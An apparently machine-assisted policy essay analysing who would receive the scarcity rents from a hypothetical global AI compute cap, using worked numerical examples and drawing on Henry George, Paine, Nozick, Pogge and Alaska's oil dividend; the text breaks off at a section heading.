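# Who owns the scarcity rents created by a global AI compute cap

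## How a compute cap creates a rent and who gets it by default

A global compute cap is a binding legal limit, agreed between states, on the computing work used for artificial intelligence. Engineers measure this work, called "compute", in operations or hours of chip time. Advocates want a cap because they think companies are building more capable AI faster than anyone is learning to control it, and because compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to police. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a regulator can find them, count them and keep them from a user. As of December 2026 no such cap is in force, and the nearest things to one are voluntary. Six technology companies signed a one-page safety agreement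 at the White House in the autumn, but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). In December the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic was still discussing limits that each laboratory might adopt for itself (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). President Trump had by then rejected a slowdown, and *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive who proposed one concedes that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be unachievable.

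If a global cap held computing below the amount companies want to use, they would bid against each other for the available hours, and the price of an hour would rise above the cost of supplying it. The difference is a scarcity rent, which could plausibly reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Whoever designs the cap also determines, deliberately or by oversight, who receives that rent.

### Scarcity rent, quasi-rent and monopoly profit

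Economists call this difference a scarcity rent, which is the part of a price above the full cost of supply that exists only because something limits the quantity. Full cost includes an ordinary return to the investor who bought the chip, because nobody would buy chips without one. Two other kinds of income look similar in a company's accounts, and mixing them up with scarcity rent causes much of the confusion about who deserves the money.

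Quasi-rent is income that pays back money already spent on equipment. Once a company has bought a chip, it will run that chip for any price that covers electricity and upkeep, because the purchase money is gone either way. A government could therefore tax away everything above running costs for a year or two without causing any chips to be shut down, but companies would later stop buying replacements. The distinction between quasi-rent and scarcity rent matters in practice because taxing quasi-rent eventually reduces the supply of compute, while taxing scarcity rent leaves it at the level set by the cap.

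Monopoly profit comes from a seller holding back output to raise the price. If that seller were split into ten rivals, they would undercut each other and the monopoly profit would disappear. Scarcity rent under a legal cap would remain, because the ten rivals together still could not sell more than the law allows. Both can occur at once, since a company that bought most of the permits under a cap could leave some unused to push the price even higher.

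The actual chip market of late 2026 has no cap, and it mixes all of these. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report on the November earnings call of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that customers are renewing leases on Nvidia's years-old Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents on the newer B300 have risen by more than 60% since its launch. Demand exceeds what companies can build and connect to power. But high rents of this kind fund new supply. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). So most of the present premium is probably quasi-rent, which will shrink if the building continues. Some of what users pay also reaches Nvidia, whose gross margin in the latest quarter was 74.8%, and part of that margin presumably comes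 from having few rivals.

A cap would come on top of all this. If the rental price of an owner's chips had doubled before the cap began, the owner could fairly say that the cap did not cause the increase. Anyone who wanted to tax or share out the rent would therefore need to estimate what the price would have been without the cap.

### A cap on use, in numbers

In a hypothetical market that starts without these complications, a chip-hour costs $2 to supply, with $0.50 going to run the chip and $1.50 to repay its purchase, including an ordinary return on the investment. Without a cap, competition among suppliers brings the price down to $2, and users buy 100 billion chip-hours a year.

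These figures are round but plausible. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October the H100, the best-known Hopper chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while advertised rates had a median of $3.53. Supplying a hundred billion hours a year would take some 11.4 million chips running day and night. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the capacity of 12 million H100s equals roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so the real market is about four times the size of the invented one. The large share given to purchase cost is also realistic. In the financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), computing equipment makes up the large majority of the cost of building a data centre. Doubling electricity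 prices would take only $441 million off the value of an American facility worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

Now governments impose a use cap, which limits how much computing people do. They issue 60 billion permits a year, each for one hour of compute. The users who value compute least drop out. The marginal user, who is the least willing to pay of those who remain, will still pay $5 for an hour. This sets the price for everybody, since no seller accepts less while someone is offering $5.

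Give the market time, so that owners stop replacing surplus chips and only enough are left for 60 billion hours. Chip owners must still receive $2 an hour, or they would not replace the rest. The permit is worth whatever remains:

permit price = $5 − $2 = $3 per hour

yearly scarcity rent = $3 × 60 billion hours = $180 billion

The $180 billion is a transfer. The remaining users pay that much more than before for the same hours, and whoever holds the permits collects it. The cap also causes a loss that nobody collects. If the values that the departed users placed on their 40 billion hours were spread evenly between $2 and $5 an hour, they lose about $60 billion a year in benefits beyond what they used to pay. This loss is the economic cost of the slowdown, to be weighed against whatever safety the cap provides, and it is the same whoever gets the rent.

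Giving the permits away would not make compute cheaper either. A company that uses a free permit gives up the $3 it could have sold it for, so using the permit still costs the company $3. The European carbon market has been a test of how much of this kind of cost firms actually add to their prices.

The most important number in the example is the $5 that the marginal user would pay, and nobody knows the real figure. If the marginal user would pay only $3, a permit is worth $1 and the total rent falls to $60 billion. An AI company pays for a huge training run partly to get ahead of its competitors, so it is hard to say what the run would be worth to it under a cap that held them all back.

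### The first years, when too many chips exist

On the day the cap begins, the world has enough chips for 100 billion hours of use a year but permits for only 60 billion. An idle chip earns nothing, so chip owners will accept any price that covers the cost of running it, and competition pushes the rental price down to that cost, $0.50 an hour. The marginal user still values an hour at $5, so a permit for one hour is worth the remaining $4.50, and all the permits together are worth $270 billion a year.

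Chip owners used to earn $1.50 above running costs on each of 100 billion hours. Now they earn nothing above running costs, so they lose $150 billion a year. Of this, $60 billion came from the 40 billion hours that no longer run, and it disappears. The other $90 billion came from hours that still run, and it is now part of the price of the permits.

So only $180 billion of the $270 billion is scarcity rent, and the remaining $90 billion is quasi-rent that has changed hands. If a government auctioned every permit in the first year and shared out the proceeds, some of that money would be what investors had counted on to recover the cost of their chips. This is the best case for compensating incumbents, meaning the companies and states that already hold chips or train the most advanced models when the cap begins. One reply is that anyone who bought chips in late 2026, when proposals for limits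 were in the news every week, took the risk knowingly, but that reply is weaker against someone who bought in 2023.

How long this phase lasts depends on the age of the chips. If companies had bought them at an even pace and each lasted five years, a fifth would wear out every year and a 40% surplus would be gone in two years. But *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, some 70% of capacity is less than a year old, and the same surplus would take about four years to clear. For most of that time, nobody would have much reason to order new chips. The $150 billion excludes chipmakers' losses, which could be severe. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone came to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

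If governments set a gentler cap, at the level of existing use, no working chip would stand idle, and the rent would start near zero and grow as demand outran supply. The early losses would instead fall on half-built data centres and orders already placed, which are also large. Eastmoney reports that Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

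### Chips that move from training to serving customers

A chip rental of $0.50 is the worst case for owners, because it assumes that the surplus chips can do nothing else. That is true under a cap on all computing, but several of the slowdown proposals of 2026 would limit only the training of new models and the research behind it. Companies could still use any number of chips to answer customers' requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical AI company that cuts research to improve its models' capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19%, and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Anthropic's reported split is not far from that starting point. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO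 filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

In the invented market, suppose that all 100 billion hours had gone to training and research, and that the cap of 60 billion covers only those uses. Suppose also that customers with other uses will take the remaining 40 billion hours at $1.20 each. No owner would then rent a chip for training at less than $1.20, so this becomes the rental price of every chip. A training permit is worth $3.80, and all the permits together are worth $228 billion a year. Chip owners lose $0.80 on each of 100 billion hours, or $80 billion instead of $150 billion. If the other customers would pay the full $2, owners lose nothing, and permits are worth $3 from the first day.

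Conditions in 2026 look closer to the mild end. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rising rental prices for old Hopper chips are consistent with this. This evidence calls for some caution because part of the demand comes from each year's better models, which a cap on training would delay.

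A cap on only some uses also needs a rule for telling them apart from the rest, and the higher the permit price, the harder companies will try to exploit that rule. With permits at $3.80, a company saves $3.80 for every training hour it can pass off as serving customers. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that their definition will sometimes count harmless work as capability research. They consider it worse to count capability research as harmless. Larsen and Dean ask companies to disclose separately the customer traffic that they later use in training.

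### A cap on chips

A stock cap limits how many chips companies make or hold, but not what they do with them. A cap set at the same 60 billion hours a year allows just under 7 million chips if they run all the time. Compute is as scarce as before, so the marginal user still pays $5 an hour. There is no permit to buy, so all of that goes to the chip's owner, who spends $0.50 on running the chip, needs $1.50 to cover its purchase price, and keeps the remaining $3. The scarcity rent is again $180 billion a year, and it goes to chip owners unless a government taxes it.

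Chip owners also do much better at the start than they did under the use cap. They have to retire chips that supply 40 billion hours, which costs them $60 billion a year in lost quasi-rent, but they gain $180 billion on the chips they keep. They come out $120 billion ahead instead of $150 billion behind. The $270 billion difference equals the value of the permits in the first years of the use cap.

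| | Use cap, first years | Use cap, after chips adjust | Stock cap, first years | Stock cap, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays per hour | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost of running the chip | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Chip owner receives above running cost | $0 | $1.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Permit holder receives | $4.50 | $3.00 | no permits | no permits |
| Permit holders' yearly income | $270 billion | $180 billion | none | none |
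| Chip owners' yearly gain or loss against no cap | −$150 billion | $0 | +$120 billion | +$180 billion |

The last column holds only if the owner of a worn-out chip has the right to replace it, which is in effect a permanent permit. Governments might instead limit chip factories' output and let anyone buy the chips. Buyers would then bid up the price of new chips until no rent was left for them. A chip that can earn back $4.50 an hour is worth three times as much as one that earns back $1.50, so the chipmaker could charge about three times the old price and collect the rent itself. Existing owners would still get a windfall from the cap, but only on the chips they had when it began.

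Where the cap binds determines who gets the rent by default, even when the cut in computing is the same. If the cap limits use, the rent goes with the permits, which the issuing body can sell or give away. If it limits how many chips can be held, the rent goes to the chips' owners. If it limits how many chips leave the factory, the rent goes to the manufacturer.

Designers choosing between a stock cap and a use cap have concerns besides who gets the money, above all whether they can verify the limit. Inspectors can check a stock cap by counting chips. To check a use cap, they need something like the system that Larsen and Dean describe, in which companies log every job on every chip, sort the jobs by purpose and submit the result to an independent auditor. Negotiators could reasonably settle on a stock cap because it is easier to check, which would give chip owners $180 billion a year without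 anyone having argued that they should have it.

A tax could undo that. In the example, a charge of $3 per hour would leave owners the $2 they need, and they would supply as much compute as before. But no world authority exists to levy it. States tax what is in their own territory, and 72% of the compute that companies have deployed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the capped stock kept those proportions, the United States could tax about $130 billion of the $180 billion, China $18 billion, and all other countries combined $32 billion.

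### Who can claim the rent

Users pay all of the rent, which gives them some claim to it. Governments could let them keep it by holding the price of a chip-hour at $2 and rationing the hours. Users who got an allocation would then keep the $180 billion, because they would pay $2 an hour for compute worth at least $5. Those without an allocation would get nothing, and the ration office would face heavy lobbying.

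States have the strongest bargaining position, because a worldwide cap cannot work unless the countries that host and make the chips agree to it. Each of them can also tax, auction or license what is within its borders. A state's claim to the money differs from its people's claim, since the government might hold the money for its citizens or spend it on something else.

Incumbents would most likely ask for free permits in proportion to their past use, a practice called grandfathering. This would make the use cap very similar to the stock cap. Companies that owned all the chips and received all the permits would lose $150 billion on the chips and gain $270 billion on the permits, which again leaves them $120 billion ahead in the first years. Few companies would benefit. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and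 a quarter of the long-run rent is $45 billion a year.

The remaining claimant is everyone. On this view, the rent belongs to everyone because it comes from a limit that people accept together to reduce a shared danger, and no company created it. The usual way to pay it out would be a dividend, an equal cash payment to each person. Split among about 8.3 billion people, $180 billion a year is about $22 each, which is little in a rich country but noticeable in the poorest ones. It is harder to explain why someone who has never owned a chip or used an AI model should own a share of the rent, and the oldest arguments for this kind of claim are about land.

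## Land and oil: the argument that rents belong to every resident

The best-known argument that a rent belongs to everyone is Henry George's, in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). George, an American journalist, had watched poverty persist in cities that were growing rich, and concluded that landowners were collecting the gains. He wanted governments to tax away the rent of land and abolish every other tax.

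### George's argument, step by step

George took his theory of rent from David Ricardo, a British economist who published it in 1817. Suppose the same work yields 100 bushels of grain a year on the best land in a district, 90 on middling land and 80 on poor land. While some of the best land is unclaimed, nobody pays rent. Once the population grows and some farmers have to use middling land, a farmer will pay up to 10 bushels a year to farm the best land instead. When farmers start ploughing the poor land too, rent rises to 20 bushels on the best land and 10 on the middling land. In Ricardo's account, rent arises only because land is limited in quantity and uneven in quality, not because of anything the landowner does.

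George defined rent narrowly, as the return to land alone. When a tenant leases a farm with a barn, the part of the payment that covers the barn is interest on capital. An owner who farms the land himself also receives rent, since he could have let it to someone else. The purchase price of land is future rent paid in advance. George's distinction between land and barn closely resembles the one between scarcity rent and the return on a chip.

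George made the moral case in the chapter *The Injustice of Private Property in Land*. He argued that people own themselves, so they own what they make and can sell it or give it away. He owned his pen because he had bought it through a chain of sales that began with the people who dug up the material and shaped it. He held that exclusive ownership has no other source. Nobody made the land, so he concluded that nobody can own it exclusively and that everyone is born with an equal right to use it. He thought that arriving first gives no one a better claim to land, just as the first guest at a banquet has no right to make the others bargain with him for the food.

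If everyone has an equal right to every field, it seems that nobody may fence one, and then nobody would drain it or plant an orchard. George's solution is the part of his argument that matters most for compute. The holder pays the community the yearly value of the bare plot, and in return keeps it undisturbed, along with everything he builds or grows on it. That value reflects how much better the plot is than land that anyone can have for nothing, so it measures what the holder is keeping from other people. George also thought the community had created this value. A plot in the middle of a city becomes expensive because other people settle, trade and build around it, even if its owner leaves it empty.

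George wrote that a government could satisfy justice by taking over all land and leasing it to the highest bidders. This is close to auctioning compute permits. He preferred a tax because tax offices already existed, owners could keep their deeds, and officials would have fewer chances to give leases to their friends. Owners would keep a small percentage of the rent for their trouble. A tax on bare land also has an economic advantage because it doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on barns leads to fewer barns.

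The pamphleteer Thomas Paine had already made the core of this case in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He argued that the uncultivated earth was common property and that farmers owned only their improvements, so they owed everyone else a ground-rent. He proposed to collect it through a 10% tax on inherited property. A national fund would then pay every person, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21, as compensation for a lost natural inheritance, and £10 a year from the age of 50. George expected the revenue from land mainly to pay for government, so Paine's plan is the closer precedent for a dividend.

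Paine applied the levy to personal property as well as land, arguing that nobody can accumulate personal property without society's help. That argument would justify a levy on the chips as well as the permits, and supports a much broader levy than George wanted. A version of Paine's argument reappeared in 2026.

### A permit compared with a plot of land

In the use cap example, the chip corresponds to the barn. People designed it, made it and paid for it, so its owner keeps the $2 an hour that covers its cost. The permit corresponds to the bare plot, and its $3 an hour would go to the public. This split is easier to make than it is for land, because permits trade separately from chips and their market price is the rent. Land assessors have to estimate how much of a house's sale price comes from the ground underneath. George conceded that some improvements eventually become indistinguishable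 from the land. He answered that the individual's right is then lost in the common right, which seems unfair to the person who made the improvement. A stock cap would also require an estimate, because the rent is part of what a chip earns.

AI companies might fairly object that an hour of compute is worth $5 partly because they invented useful things to do with it. But the permit price leaves each company the value of its own inventions. A company with a secret method that makes an hour worth $12 pays $2 for the chip and $3 for the permit, and keeps $7. The permit price depends on the cap and on the value of an hour to the marginal user, which comes from methods that many companies share and from what customers will pay. If governments lifted the cap, permits would be worth nothing the next day, but an hour on the chip would still cost $2.

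The case against letting private owners keep the rents is stronger for permits than for land. A farmer's grandparents may have bought the farm with their wages, and no government created the land. A permit's price comes entirely from a public rule, and a company that receives permits free has done nothing to create their value, unless it lobbied for the cap.

The case for paying everyone is weaker because George's premise about nature does not apply to chips. Land existed before anybody, and a fence keeps later arrivals from something they could otherwise have used. Nobody is born with a right to run chips that other people designed and manufactured. George's reasoning can even work against the public's claim. If makers may use their products as they like, a $3 charge for permission to run one's own chip looks rather like the toll on labour that he condemned.

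Defenders of a dividend therefore need a different justification, and one candidate is risk. If training advanced AI endangers everyone, nobody has a right to do it without limit, and those who still do some of it could owe a payment to all the people they expose. This supports equal shares, since everyone shares the danger. But the size of the rent has little to do with how great the danger is. If customers' demand for AI doubled while the danger stayed the same, the rent would rise. And if the cap made training safe, the rent would still be large, but there would be no danger to compensate people for.

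The other candidate is the liberty to run as much computing as one can pay for, which everyone had under the law before the cap. Governments take that liberty from everybody and return a limited amount of it to permit holders, who ought to pay for what the rest have given up. This is closer to George's argument, because the permit price measures the value of the exclusion. The objection that most people never had any use for the liberty would defeat George's argument too. A baby born in a London slum had no use for the Duke of Westminster's estates, but George thought the baby had as much right to them as the duke's eldest son. The doubtful step is treating a legal liberty as a natural resource. Someone who rejects that step can still accept that the rent is public money, but will see no reason to prefer equal payments to residents over, say, safety research or lower taxes.

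### Buyers who paid the full price

Even readers who accepted George's principles worried about people who had bought land honestly. Suppose a plot yields $1,000 a year in rent and investors expect a 5% return. The plot sells for $20,000, and the buyer earns no more on it than on any other investment. If the government then takes all the rent, the buyer loses the $20,000, while some earlier owner keeps the windfall.

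The British philosopher Herbert Spencer thought private titles to land were invalid, but he still considered fair treatment of people who had bought land one of the hardest problems society would have to solve. John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in which the state would value all land generously and take only later increases in value that the owners had not caused.

George rejected both positions in the chapter *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*. If the state bought owners out at market prices, it would have to pay them interest worth at least as much as the rent, because land prices already include the increases buyers expect. The public would gain nothing for years. He also argued that rent comes out of this year's work, so an owner with an unjust title takes something new every year, and that nobody gains a right to keep robbing people by having done it for a long time. He added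 that courts give nothing to an innocent buyer whose land turns out to belong to someone else.

The comparison with a bad title is probably the weakest of these replies, because the state registered the deeds, enforced them and taxed the sales. People who relied on that have a complaint against the state even if nobody should have owned land. Mill's plan takes this complaint into account, but it leaves most of the existing rent with current landowners.

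The difficulty is much smaller for compute if governments act early. Nobody has paid for a permit on the day a cap begins, and the scarcity rent starts from zero, so Mill's rule of taking only future increases would collect nearly all of it. People have paid for chips, but George would let them keep the return on those because chips are improvements. In the first years of the use cap, when permits bring in $270 billion a year, a consistent follower of George would give back the $90 billion that is quasi-rent.

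The same problem arises if governments give permits away permanently. A permanent right to one $3 chip-hour a year would sell for about $60 at the same 5%, and all 60 billion such rights would be worth $3.6 trillion. Ten years later, many of them would belong to pension funds that had paid the full price, and a government that wanted the rent back would face the complaint that troubled Mill. Permits that expire after a year or two prevent this, because buyers pay only for the period the permit covers.

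### Libertarian objections and a libertarian reply

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that unowned things belong to nobody, rather than to everyone, and that a person may take one as long as this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed unowned. He thought private property usually meets that condition because it makes economies more productive. He also asked why someone who works on a thing should get the whole thing and not just the value they added. He answered that nobody had devised a workable scheme for separating that value from the rest, and he dismissed George's scheme in passing. A market in permits is arguably such a scheme, because the price of a permit includes no value that the chip's owner added.

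The book's treatment of risk is more awkward for advocates of a dividend. Nozick allowed a community to forbid acts that only risk harming others, but he required it to compensate anyone the ban puts at a real disadvantage, such as an epileptic barred from driving. Chip owners could cite this requirement. If a government covered their full loss in the first years of the example, they would get $150 billion of the $270 billion a year, leaving $120 billion for everyone else. Nozick's rule would probably give them less, since it compensates for disadvantages and not for every lost profit. Their claim would also shrink as the old chips wore out.

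Murray Rothbard, a more radical American libertarian, thought it absurd that a newborn child in Pakistan should own a share of a wheat field in Iowa that someone else had just cleared. He also argued that landowners do a useful job by finding the best use for each site, and that they would stop if the state took all the rent. Permits can avoid this second problem because companies bid for them and can resell them, so no official has to decide which company has the best use for an hour of compute. Rothbard's example of the child also raises the question of how far "everyone" extends, which philosophers of global justice have examined in much more depth.

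Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves but disagree with him about who owns natural resources. Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so those who hold more than their share owe the difference to a global fund. Peter Vallentyne would also have holders of natural resources pay for them, but he would use the money to equalise people's opportunities for a good life, so those with worse prospects would get more. If a fund followed Vallentyne's approach and paid the example's yearly rent only to the tenth of humanity with the worst prospects, each of them would get about $217, compared with $22 under an equal split.

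Neither Steiner's theory nor Nozick's covers permits directly, because both concern resources that nobody made. Steiner's is easier to extend because he derives rights to resources from an equal right to freedom. A cap takes the same freedom from everyone, so a left-libertarian could argue that a permit gives its holder more than an equal share of the freedom that remains. Nozick's followers would reply that people who lost nothing of value have no claim. The two sides therefore disagree about whether excluding people from compute must harm them before they are owed compensation.

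### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents an equal cash dividend since 1982, with money that originally came from oil. The state already owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, the largest oil field in the country, and leased the right to drill, so it did not have to take the rent from a private owner. A government that auctions permits from the first day is in the same position. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's mineral income into a Permanent Fund, which invests the money because the state can sell its oil only once.

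The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, gave each adult one unit for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. In the first year the longest-standing residents would have received $1,050 and a newcomer $50. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had arrived in 1978, sued. Alaska's highest court upheld the plan in *Williams v. Zobel*. Justice Dimond dissented, objecting that only twenty years of residence separated those who would get $1,050 from those who would get $50.

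The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Alaska had argued that the plan encouraged people to stay and to manage the fund prudently, and that it rewarded them for past contributions. The Court found that paying more for years already spent in Alaska had no rational connection to the first two aims, and that the third was not a legitimate purpose for a state. If states could reward past contributions this way, they could also allot other benefits by length of residence and sort citizens into permanent classes. Alaska then paid every eligible resident the same $1,000.

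Free permits in proportion to past computing would resemble Alaska's rejected plan, since both divide a common asset by how long or how much the recipient has already taken part. The ruling applies to American states' treatment of their citizens, so it does not decide the matter for compute. AI companies would also have a better claim to have contributed something, since they built the industry, whereas long-time Alaskans had not put the oil in the ground. But the judges' reasoning is still relevant, because a past contribution may deserve a reward without entitling anyone to a larger share of an asset that the contribution did not create.

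A common worry about paying everyone is that people will stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) tested this by comparing Alaska after 1982 with a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. They chose the weights to match Alaska as closely as possible before the dividend payments began. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The dividend had no effect on overall employment. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, which implies that a little over a tenth of people would have worked part-time without the dividend.

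Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, but that residents spent the money locally and so created jobs for others. Businesses that sell to local customers did better than those that compete with producers elsewhere, which fits this explanation. The evidence comes only from Alaska, which also abolished its income tax in 1980, so the dividend was not the only change. The finding still makes it hard to argue that a dividend of one or two thousand dollars a year makes large numbers of people stop working. A worldwide payment of $22 would hardly affect anyone's decisions about work in a rich country, and Alaska offers little guidance about its effect in very poor ones.

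The dividend has been less secure than the fund. The fund stood at $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent $3.8 billion to the state, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That yearly transfer pays for the dividend as well as schools and police. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like any other spending, so residents are not guaranteed a set amount.

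Legislators have used that freedom. In 2024 negotiators agreed on a dividend of about $1,360, a quarter of the yearly draw on the fund, plus an energy payment (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*, 2024). In 2025 the dividend was $1,000. In April 2026 the budget reached the state House floor with a dividend of roughly $3,800, which the House cut to $1,500 before passing the bill (KMXT, 2026). The final figure was again $1,000, plus a $200 energy payment that KSTK (2026) attributes to higher oil revenue during the war with Iran. Nearly 600,000 people qualified (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026), so the dividend, excluding the energy payment, came to about $600 million, or roughly a sixth of what the fund sent to the state.

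Some politicians would end Alaska's dividend altogether. Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* that former governor Bill Walker, who was running for the office again, proposed ending it after a final payment of $10,000 to close much of the state's budget gap. The payment would cost about $6 billion, or ten years of dividends at the present level. Keithley argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. The arithmetic supports this, since a $1,000 cut takes the same amount from a cleaner as from a surgeon, which few taxes do.

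A law capping compute therefore has to say whether residents own the money or only receive what the budget can spare. Governments could also save the money, as Alaska does, though for a different reason. Oil runs out, whereas permits can be sold every year until the cap is lifted. If governments saved all $180 billion a year for ten years and then lifted the cap, they would have $1.8 trillion before any investment returns. Drawing 5% a year would pay each person in the world about $11 annually, half the yearly revenue per person under the cap.

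### The AI wealth funds of 2026

Several 2026 proposals to give the public a stake in AI look like Alaska's fund at first sight. In April, OpenAI released a policy paper that suggested a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund would give every citizen a stake, including those who own no shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the fund as one of a set of ideas to start a conversation, so it commits nobody to any amount.

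Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is far more specific. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that gives the federal government a 50% share in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If a company also has other businesses, the public would own a share of only its AI business, Broadband Breakfast reports. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects 5% dividends to pay every American $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. But the big technology companies have usually paid dividends of far less than 5%, and many younger AI companies pay none.

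Sanders defends the bill with reasoning much like Paine's about personal property. AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", he told the Senate in a speech that Thomson Reuters quotes, so its wealth must benefit humanity. In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office cites funds "from Norway to Alaska" as precedents and argues that the public should share in wealth from a public resource. Alaska is an imperfect precedent, because the state owned its oil before anyone pumped it. The bill would take half of companies that private investors already own, on the theory that the companies' work draws on common knowledge.

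Anthropic has voluntarily committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations". ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation earlier in the year at close to $1 trillion, which would make 5% worth about $50 billion. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and two days after the announcement it had not yet explained how the fund would choose its beneficiaries. Paine insisted that his payments were a right and not charity, but no one outside Anthropic has a right to anything from this fund.

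All three plans share out AI companies' profits, whatever their source. The value of a company's shares reflects its inventions, its past spending on chips, any monopoly power and any scarcity rent it keeps. A half share is therefore a poor way to collect a compute rent. Under the stock cap in the example, half ownership gives the public $1.50 of the $3 scarcity rent on each hour, plus $0.75 of the money that pays for the chip. George's rule would take the full $3 and nothing else.

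Share funds and permit dividends also give the public opposite interests in a use cap. In the first years of the example, a fund with a half share in the chip owners would bear $75 billion of their yearly loss, while a fund that collected the permit money would take in $270 billion. Americans who relied on a yearly cheque from AI shares would have a financial reason to vote against the cap.

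## The Global Resources Dividend: the argument that rents belong to the whole world

Alaska's dividend goes only to Alaskans, and Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, but a global compute cap would bind people everywhere. The German philosopher Thomas Pogge has made the best-known proposal for sharing resource rents across borders. He called it a global resources tax in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994) and the Global Resources Dividend in *Eradicating Systemic Poverty* (2001, later updated). He wanted a plan modest enough for rich countries to accept and simple enough to run without a world government.

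### What Pogge would charge and whom he would pay

Each state keeps full control of the natural resources in its territory. Saudi Arabia does not have to pump oil, but if it does, it owes a charge proportional to the oil's value, whether Saudis burn the oil or sell it. Pogge would consider similar charges on farmland and on the use of air and water to carry away pollution. He compares humanity's stake to preferred stock, which gives its holders part of a company's earnings and no say in running it. Pogge asks for a small part of a resource's value, whereas George wanted nearly all the rent of land.

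Governments would make the payments and could raise the money however they liked. Pogge expects most of the cost to reach consumers through higher prices, so Japan, which has no oil of its own, would bear part of the charge on oil. He calculated in 1994 that a charge of $2 a barrel would raise about a sixth of the money he wanted and add about five cents to a gallon of petrol.

His target was up to 1% of world income, or about $270 billion a year in 1994 and $450 billion in 2005. He thought this would be enough because the gap between rich and poor had built up over centuries, as rich societies used each advantage to gain the next, and a small but permanent transfer could stop it from opening again. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) puts world output in 2023 at $107 trillion, so 1% would now be more than $1 trillion. The $180 billion rent in the compute example is about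 a sixth of that.

If all governments were reasonably just, the money would go to the governments of the poorest countries, according to population and income per person. Pogge leaves out inequality within a country, because counting it would let a government get more money by neglecting its poor. Where rulers would steal the funds, the agency in charge would bypass them by using United Nations programmes, charities or direct cash payments. If none of these worked in a country, the agency would spend the money elsewhere. Economists and international lawyers would write the rules, which would reward governments for reducing poverty. Unlike aid donors, the paying countries could not demand political favours, because the recipients would be entitled to the money.

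If a country refused to pay, the others would tax their trade with it until they had raised what it owed plus the cost of collecting it. Pogge concedes that this would work only while the United States and the European Union took part. A compute cap would likewise work only while the United States and China took part.

Selling permits has one clear advantage over Pogge's charge. A new charge on oil raises its price, and some of the people who pay more are poor. Selling permits does not raise the price of compute, because users would pay the same $5 an hour if companies got the permits free.

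### Pogge's three grounds

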